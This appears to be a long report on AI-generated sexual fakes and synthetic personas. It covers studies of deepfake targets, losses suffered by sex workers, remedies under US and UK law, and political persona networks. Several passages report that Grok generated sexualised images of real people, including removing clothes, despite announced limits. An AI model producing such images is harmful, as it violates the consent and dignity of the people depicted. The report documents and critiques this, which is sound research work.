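Three studies from 2026 counted fakes of real people or requests for them. None was about personas that sell nudes, but together they indicate whom people choose when they can get a fake picture of anyone.

| Study | Material | Who the targets were | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests on Civitai, October 2023 to January 2025 | 323 requests were for real people, 289 of them women | Counts what people asked for, not what they made |
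| Cui and colleagues | 24,105 sexual fakes on 4chan, January to March 2026 | 55.78% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities | The software that identified celebrities was right 88% of the time |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok made an image, February to March 2026 | 80.9% of the people sexualised looked feminine, and 22.7% were private individuals | Labels such as "private individual" were right only 52% of the time |

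Actors were the largest group in the Civitai requests that Ghosh and colleagues examined, followed by influencers, adult performers and others. Only 24 of the 323 requests were for explicit material, and these paid about $6 on average. That count probably understates the problem, because most requests on the site were for reusable tools, and someone with a tool that reproduces an actress's face can later use it to make nudes.

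Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued. It also displays a notice that pictures of real people must not be sexual. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but only 58% of the explicit ones. Other users questioned one request, and the customer replied that the woman was his wife. Nobody could check this, and the site gave her no way to confirm it.

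The 4chan figure of 55.78% is a share of pictures and videos, not of people. Ordinary people probably made up a larger share of the people depicted, since 2,700 celebrities accounted for all the other items and most ordinary people appeared only a few times. If the software's mistakes all ran in one direction, the true share of items could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. Cui and colleagues also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so BlackWidOF would count as one but MG, one of the women in the Arizona lawsuit, would not.

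The paper contrasts its result with earlier research, in which only 4.7% of targets were not celebrities, and concludes that the abuse has spread to ordinary people. Some of the difference arises because the earlier figure is from MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrities, while 4chan has no such rule. The technical explanation for the spread is still convincing. Training a model on a particular woman used to take about 20 clear photographs, which mostly limited targets to celebrities, but newer tools need just one.

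*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) repeatedly sampled Grok's latest public replies on X. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised picture of a real person and get one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, about 3% of all conversations in which Grok made an image. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual. Not all the pictures were nudes. About 42% of the conversations involved removing clothes or showing more of the body, while in others users asked for things like a bunny costume.

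The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. In January, before the study began, X had announced new limits on Grok's editing of images of real people. The limits evidently did not stop the practice, but without earlier data nobody can tell whether they reduced it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that harms of this kind are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The three studies add little to those data, because a count of pictures on three sites doesn't show how many women were harmed.

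### Lost income and distress

AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* draws on 25 accounts by victims of fake nudes, including several sex workers. All the sex workers interviewed said they had lost income because they were now afraid to advertise in their usual places. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, was afraid to work for months after their former girlfriend sent fake nudes of them to their family and the pictures spread online. Annie also had to move, because the original photos showed parts of their home and neighbourhood that gave away the address.

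These interviews describe kinds of loss but don't measure how common they are, and the reporter works for a sex workers' rights organisation, which may have affected whom she could reach. But income lost out of fear is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear as someone else's sale.

The income a persona takes from the woman whose body it uses is harder to estimate. Each of Sophie Skye's subscribers paid $20 a month, but many would never have subscribed to BlackWidOF or White, so the operator's income is a poor measure of what the women lost. The cost of fighting back is clearer. Ashley Suarez's family went into debt to pay for searches for the altered videos.

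A fake image can upset a woman even if she sells nudes. Laura, a British sex worker, felt sick when she found a fake picture of herself kissing a famous person, though it was much tamer than what she sells. She objected that somebody else had decided what she would appear to do. People asked her what she had expected, a version of the argument sometimes made that a woman who sells nudes has little to lose from a fake one. Julie, a Brazilian journalist who has never sold nudes, heard the same question from her friends after harassers used Grok to make fake nudes of her, so the argument seems to apply to any woman who has ever posted a photograph.

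Sex workers disagree about AI. Lily Phillips and Lana Rhoades license digital twins and see them as a way to earn more with less work. Ashley, the organiser who spoke to Dickson about Claudia, thought customers would pay extra for a real person, which suggests AI is more a cheap competitor than a disaster. AI has mainly frightened Laura and Annie.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how well known the performers are. A star with millions of followers can sell a licence to use her likeness, but a creator with a few thousand is unlikely to receive an offer and may encounter the technology only as competition or theft. None of these performers defends copying a woman without her consent.

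### Legal remedies

#### Copyright

Copyright is often the quickest way to remove a stolen video, but it protects the recording rather than the woman in it, and it normally belongs to whoever filmed the video. BlackWidOF probably owns the clips she recorded herself, while a studio may own many of White's scenes and would have to file the complaint for her.

Replacing the face in a clip is no defence to a copyright claim, because the new version still copies most of the original. The copyright owner only has to identify the original, and doesn't have to prove that anyone could recognise her in the face-swapped version.

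In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives platforms a strong reason to act on valid copyright complaints, because they risk liability for the infringement if they don't. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Qiwei and colleagues posted AI-generated nudes on X and then reported them. X promptly removed the pictures reported for copyright infringement, but after more than three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity.

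A copyright complaint must include contact details, which the platform may pass on to the uploader, so a performer who hides her legal name may need to pay an agent to complain for her. If the uploader objects, the platform may restore the video unless the performer goes to court. Copyright also does little for someone like Brewer if the generator produced a new picture that doesn't copy a particular photograph.

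#### Likeness rights

Many American states let people sue over the commercial use of their name or likeness. In California, a successful plaintiff can recover at least $750 and the profits from the use. In principle, these laws fit the cases of Brewer and Rose well, since the impostors used their faces and names to attract customers. However, the impostors are hard to find. A court can order a paid page to reveal who passed its identity check, but that takes a lawyer, and the operator may live abroad. The women in the Arizona lawsuit are unusual because they have named defendants.

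English law has no general right to one's own image. When the singer Rihanna sued the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it, she won only because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. Rose could make a similar argument about accounts that use her name, but a woman whose face the operator has removed could not, because no customer thinks she has approved anything.

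#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In May 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' content to offer a way to report such images, and to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that don't comply face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

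The FTC enforces the removal duty. It has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests, although the letters are not a formal finding that they broke the law. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people whose pictures are still online after 48 hours. By early December it had apparently not brought a case against any platform under the Act.

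There is little evidence yet on whether the Act works. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House passed the Act midway through that period, and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. The study used other kinds of pornography on the same forums to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted without these events. The actual numbers were at or above the estimates on all three forums, and there was no sign that anyone was taking the images down.

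This shows that the prospect of a new law deterred few people. The total number of deepfakes may not have risen, though, because the increase could have come from MrDeepfakes users moving elsewhere. The study also ended before platforms had to remove anything, so it doesn't test the 48-hour rule.

The Act also leaves out people who profit from the trade without posting pictures. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums where people make sexual fakes, found that users knew the Act covered platforms and people who share images, but did not cover people who teach others to make them, promote them or request them. Someone who sells a course on making personas from stolen videos may therefore face less legal risk under the Act than the students who follow the instructions.

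Even a good removal process can deter sex workers from using it. AlgorithmWatch reports that most platforms ask for identifying information before they take pictures down, which could expose a performer's legal name. X removed the pictures Julie reported, but this didn't help her find the people who had posted them.

#### Britain

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024, even if the person who shares it doesn't mean to cause distress. The law also covers images that only appear to show the victim. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. These newer offences go further than the American Act, which deals with publication.

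Police do not always apply such laws well. They told Laura they could do little because her picture was AI-generated and nobody could know whether it was really her. That is a poor reason under current law. A better one may have been that a picture of a kiss probably doesn't count as intimate.

The Online Safety Act requires websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom sent formal demands for information to 4chan and another forum they studied. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to respond, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over pictures made with Grok. Ofcom has less power over a forum with no staff or money in Britain.

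### When the operator replaces the face

Laws on intimate images mostly assume that the victim is the person viewers think they see. In a face-swapped video, viewers think they see "Sophie Skye", and the woman whose body is shown may be the only person who knows it is hers.

A woman can have legal protection even when her face isn't shown. In 1984, New York's highest court considered an advertisement that showed a woman and her daughter bathing naked, photographed from behind. Neither face was visible, but the woman's husband recognised them. The court held that a jury could find them identifiable from features such as their hair, build and posture. Suarez's followers similarly recognised her parents' home, although a court might give less weight to a room than to a body.

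The TAKE IT DOWN Act also defines a person as identifiable if an image shows a distinguishing characteristic other than the face, such as a unique birthmark. MG's tattoos would probably qualify. A woman with no tattoos or unusual marks would have a much weaker case, even if she could prove with the original video that the body was hers.

Three other limits in the Act matter at least as much:

- An AI-generated or altered image counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture *of that individual*. A video of BlackWidOF with Sophie's face doesn't look like an authentic video of BlackWidOF, because the face is wrong.
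- The crime doesn't cover what the woman voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Prosecutors would therefore struggle with nude videos that a performer had sold herself. The removal duty has no such exception, so she may still be able to get the video taken down.
- The image must show nudity or sexual conduct. The clips that operators post on Instagram to attract customers usually show neither.

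British law seems slightly better suited to protecting women whose bodies are shown with someone else's face. The offence of sharing an intimate image doesn't expressly require the victim to be identifiable, and a face-swapped nude video still shows her body. But there is an exception for images she had already agreed to share publicly. It is unclear how far this covers videos she sold only to subscribers, or a version with a different face.

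For a woman like BlackWidOF, copyright is usually the better tool, even though it treats the unauthorized use of her body as the theft of a video file. It doesn't help women who don't own the recording, such as a performer whose studio owns an old scene but has lost interest in it.

Legislators could close much of the legal gap by covering any intimate image made from a recording of a real person without her consent, even if viewers cannot recognise her. She would prove her claim by producing the original, as she already does in a copyright complaint. Film-makers who put an actor's face on a body double would not need an exception, because the double consents by contract. The rule would still not help a woman who never finds the altered video.

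## Effects on politics and public trust

Most people who come across a synthetic persona see only a picture and a caption and never visit her paid page. In the best-known cases, the caption is about politics. Jessica Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments in about four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Brazilian transport official's verified account liked most of her photos and called her beautiful.

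### Why politics helps to sell nudes

Social media sites largely choose what to show people by predicting how they will react. For each post that a user might see, the software estimates the chance of a like, a comment, a share and so on, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The posts with the highest scores appear first. Instagram doesn't publish its weights, but Twitter released a set in 2023, with 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a swimsuit picture with a harmless caption has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Those two reactions give it a score of 0.025 + 0.027, or 0.052. If a caption about deporting immigrants cuts the chance of a like to 4% but raises the chance of a reply to 1%, the score is 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.155. The post ranks much higher, although fewer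 people like it. Twitter also subtracted points if a viewer was likely to block or report the account, so an angry caption helps only if it draws replies without making too many viewers likely to do either.

Angry people rarely subscribe, but their comments help a post reach others who might. If one viewer in 10,000 subscribes, a post with 300 views will usually bring in no subscribers, while one with 50,000 views will bring in about five. This is why Sam, who ran the Emily Hart account, welcomed angry comments from liberals.

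An operator doesn't have to believe the captions, and Sam didn't believe his. The method may even be easier for someone who doesn't care, because an invented woman has no friends or future employers to offend. EJ Dickson told KQED that the real performer Brandi Love is a vocal Trump supporter but rarely posts about politics. Dickson thought Emily's customers were also paying for her politics, since they could imagine a beautiful woman who agreed with them about everything.

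Fortune (2024) reports that Cyabra, a company that detects bots, analysed more than 40,000 profiles and found that female ones got over three times as many views as male ones on average. Those presented as young got the most views.

AI-generated political personas don't have to sell nude images. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated Trump supporters but mentions no paid pages. In three of the videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court say the same line, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." TikTok reviewed the accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were trying to attract engagement. Neither the Times nor its experts found similar left-leaning networks,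 but the newspaper had set out to track pro-Trump posts.

### Two warnings

Joan Donovan, a media researcher at Boston University, told the Washington Post that the biggest risk is that such accounts become a "bot army" for propaganda, disinformation or wartime talking points. "We don't even know if selling feet pics is Jessica Foster's final form," she said. An operator with a million followers can send them a new message at any time at no extra cost, and the followers don't know who writes the captions. An operator who posts opinions he doesn't hold to earn tips might also post them for a fee.

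Sam Gregory of Witness was more concerned with the pictures themselves. Image generators can now repeatedly place the same invented woman next to real leaders, so she seems to be at the centre of actual events. Gregory said a beautiful woman "so proximate to power" has a different cachet from the many others online. A picture of Foster on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran also shows where Trump supposedly was that day and with whom, and a follower could absorb this while paying attention only to her.

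There is no evidence that Foster's pictures changed what anyone believed about the war, and many were too outlandish to be mistaken for news. But another invented woman has reached a much larger audience with a more damaging claim. Trump posted a video of a platinum-blonde avatar making unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, according to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026). The avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day. Her account had about 51,000 followers, far fewer than Trump's, so a famous person's repost may matter more than a persona's own audience.

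### The Iranian soldier videos

In early 2026, hundreds of videos showed AI-generated Iranian women in uniform saying "Habibi [Arabic for "my dear"], come to Iran", a play on a popular travel meme. The BBC found that the clips followed closely coordinated scripts and that most of the accounts were less than a month old, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*.

Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes a TikTok network whose videos of female fighter pilots got more than 25 million views within days. The accounts used the same caption about "freedom, justice, and human rights" and added hashtags from Iran's protest movement, such as #WomanLifeFreedom, so people searching for the protests could find videos of cheerful pilots working for the government the protesters opposed. McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at Alethea,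 told ThePrint that the videos present Iran as strong and as "treating women fairly".

Like Foster, these pilots were attractive women in uniform with a link to the news. But Foster was one character with months of posts and a paid page, while the pilots were interchangeable. Their accounts had posted only pro-government material, and neither Alethea nor the BBC, as reported by NDTV, mentions nudes for sale. Somebody apparently created the accounts for the videos instead of converting an existing business.

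It is also unclear whether whoever ran the network was working for Iran. Alethea, which sells software for finding such networks, calls this one an apparent information operation, partly because of its timing, but could not definitively attribute it. The new accounts, copied captions and popular meme would also fit an attempt to farm views. ThePrint reports that TikTok removed 52 accounts under its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content, but the removals don't establish whether Iran was involved.

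Other AI videos from the same war showed American soldiers in tears or in freezing weather. One included the line "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?", according to Tuquero (2026), a journalist at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. That sounds more like the work of someone collecting followers than of a government, but viewers see the same false picture of the war whoever made it.

### Has any persona made the switch?

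No reporter or researcher appears to have documented a persona that sold AI-generated nudes and later became a propaganda account. Foster's case can't test Donovan's prediction, because Instagram removed the account soon after the Post exposed it. An operator could sell an account quietly, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

The closest precedent predates image generators and involved 940 accounts that Twitter linked to a Chinese state operation against the Hong Kong protests. Twitter released data on the accounts in 2019, and *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* (Uren, Thomas and Wallis, 2019) found that many were old spam or marketing accounts, including some that had posted pornography. Such accounts often cost a few dollars or less. One with 14,000 followers was up for auction on October 2, 2016, and four days later it posted that it had a new owner.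 When the network turned to the protests in June 2019, its central accounts included several that promoted the sex industry.

This shows that propagandists will buy accounts whose followers came for sexual content, but not that doing so influences those followers. Only 112 of the accounts targeted the protests directly, with about 1,600 tweets. Uren and colleagues considered the operation blunt and hastily assembled because its accounts had not tried to join the communities they were supposed to influence. A man who followed an account for Indonesian-language pornography has little reason to care about Hong Kong's extradition bill. Foster's followers would be a better audience for propaganda about Trump, since many of them also followed the account for its politics.

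A Polish case involves AI-generated women but no nudes. A TikTok account that had posted English-language entertainment since May 2023 changed its name to "Prawilne Polki" on December 13, 2025, and began posting videos of young women calling for Poland to leave the European Union. It got 200,000 impressions and nearly 20,000 likes in two weeks, according to *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit* (Galka Reczko, 2025). Polskie Radio reports that each video featured a different woman and that the account's old posts were still visible.

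A Polish government spokesperson blamed Russia because of the Russian syntax in the recordings, according to LexisNexis' *Poland urges Brussels to probe TikTok over AI-generated content*. Aleksandra Wójtowicz, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, thought it wasn't clear who was responsible.

Iranian operators have also built an audience on one subject and then used it for another. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) identified at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that posed as people in the Americas and the British Isles. Most of the British and Irish personas were women with stolen or AI-generated profile pictures, according to The Jerusalem Post. The accounts posted about causes such as Scottish independence until the war began on February 28, 2026, and then switched to supporting the Iranian government (Tuquero, 2026). But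 they were political from the start, so the operators only moved from one political subject to another.

Some people would pay for such a service. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, which runs synthetic influencers in bulk for advertisers, told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had approached the company. He said Doublespeed turned them down but that many other companies accept such contracts. A ready-made audience would be useful to these clients, since propaganda accounts often struggle to find one. OpenAI, for example, reported that most posts from one covert campaign it investigated got little or no visible engagement.

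### Believing fakes and doubting real people

People can wrongly believe that a woman they see online exists, or wrongly decide that a real one is fake. Becoming more suspicious in general reduces the first error but increases the second. In two online experiments, warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to think real videos were fake.

When voters mistake AI personas for real people, the political harm depends less on any one persona than on how many there are. A voter who sees 300 friendly young Trump supporters may conclude that their opinion is more common than it is, even if a handful of operators run all the accounts. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, described this to the Times as an "illusion of a consensus". This can happen even if the personas say nothing false, as long as the voter believes the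 women are real.

Mistaking real images for AI-generated ones mostly harms real people. Someone accused a photographer named Alex of using AI to generate a portrait she had taken in an abandoned house, according to DIYPhotography's *AI Was Trained on Real Photos*. Alex had behind-the-scenes pictures from the shoot, but many people who post selfies would have none.

Other accusations are hard to resolve. In 2026 a user on X accused Prudence, a plus-size South African fashion model with more than 50,000 TikTok followers, of being AI-generated. TimesLIVE's *Is your favourite fashion influencer real?* (2026) notes that she seems to post only still pictures but doesn't establish whether she exists. Viewers also argued over whether a woman who advertised a hygiene product from her car was real or AI-generated, and PetaPixel's *The Internet Can’t Figure Out If This Woman is Real or AI-Generated*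 (2024) reports that she was both.

There is no well-known case of the public wrongly deciding that a real woman who sells nudes was AI-generated. Such mistakes could easily go unnoticed, because a subscriber who has doubts can cancel without explaining. The performer would lose the income without learning why, so she could not correct the mistake.

The Iranian videos may also have made it harder to judge footage of real women. In April 2026, Iranian state television showed clips of armed women in convoys with the Revolutionary Guard. Researchers and social media users pointed to visual inconsistencies that might indicate AI or editing, but Euronews (2026) could not verify the videos. The researcher Mahsa Alimardani told the BBC that fabricated war videos make it "far more difficult to document genuine evidence", UNB reports.

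Doubt about whether images are real can also protect people. If everyone knows that nudes are easy to fake, a fake does less damage to the reputation of a woman like Kylie Brewer, and a woman whose private pictures leak can say that they are AI-generated. But a politician caught on video can also falsely claim that the video is AI-generated.

### Evidence from Community Notes

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent study of how misleading AI images spread. It uses data from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets volunteers write corrections to posts. A note becomes public once enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. The study started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 in which volunteers had labelled a post misleading. It kept only those about images or videos that were still available,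 which left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos.

Keyword searches and an AI model sorted the posts into three groups: real material with a false description, edited material and AI-generated material. The researchers checked 600 posts by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the group.

To measure which kinds of post spread best, they defined a post as viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. They then calculated:

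virality share = share of a group among viral posts / share of that group among all posts

A value above 1 means that the group is overrepresented among viral posts.

| Measure | False description | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Share of videos | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Virality share, images | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Virality share, videos | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
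| Median time to first note, images | 9.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Median time to first note, videos | 9.1 hours | 9.8 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Image posts on which raters agreed about a note | 28.4% | 30.4% | 30.5% |
| Video posts on which raters agreed about a note | 29.5% | 29.9% | 36.2% |

AI-generated posts were therefore more likely than the others to go viral, and they took longer to receive a first note. For videos, raters were also clearly more likely to agree on a note once it was written. Likes made up more of the engagement with AI posts, while real material with a false description attracted relatively more replies and reposts. The study doesn't separate AI pictures with divisive captions from those without, so this difference doesn't necessarily contradict Sam's method.

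The results can't show how common or influential nude-selling personas are. The study has no category for them, covers only X, and leaves out deleted posts. It also includes only posts that a volunteer thought needed correcting, and a selfie captioned "good morning" makes no obvious claim to correct. If volunteers mostly notice AI pictures that are already popular, the virality figures will be too high for AI posts in general.

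Some volunteers who accuse others of being fake cite chatbots as evidence, most often Grok. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors and AI models on about 21,700 images from the notes, a version of Grok wrongly flagged 21% of the authentic ones. The rates for the others ranged from 15% to 31%. A volunteer who cites Grok as evidence that a woman is AI-generated may therefore be accusing a real person.

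### What AI adds to stolen photos

People used photos of attractive women for politics well before AI could generate such images. In 2024 the Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit, found 16 accounts that used photos of European influencers to pose as young women who supported Trump, according to Arab News. They were among 56 accounts in what looked like a coordinated campaign. The year before, somebody had used a real Trump supporter's photos for a left-wing "rage bait" account, the Post reports. In the Community Notes figures, real pictures and videos with false descriptions still far outnumber AI-generated ones, which also supports the sceptics.

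AI saves operators money when they need a woman to say a particular sentence or appear at a particular event. It doesn't make a single picture cheaper, because a stolen photo costs nothing. Lakhani estimated that each pro-Trump avatar post cost $1 to $3 to generate. At that rate, the 37 videos posted by one account the Times followed would have cost $37 to $111. Doublespeed advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person, $40,000 creator team for a tenth of the cost. The company has a reason to exaggerate, but even several times that price would be much cheaper than hiring the team.

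Low costs also let operators experiment. The woman in those 37 videos changed appearance six times, her brown hair turning blonde and her brown eyes blue, perhaps to test which version different audiences preferred. An operator who steals a real woman's photos is limited to those she has posted, and she may recognise herself and complain.

Easily generated personas may even make Donovan's scenario less likely in its original form. Uren and colleagues thought the operators in 2019 bought old accounts because they had no time to build credible ones. By 2026, some of the accounts with Iranian pilots had hundreds of thousands of followers within days, although Alethea suspected artificial amplification. A propagandist who can attract that many followers with new accounts has less need to buy an old one from somebody who sells nudes.
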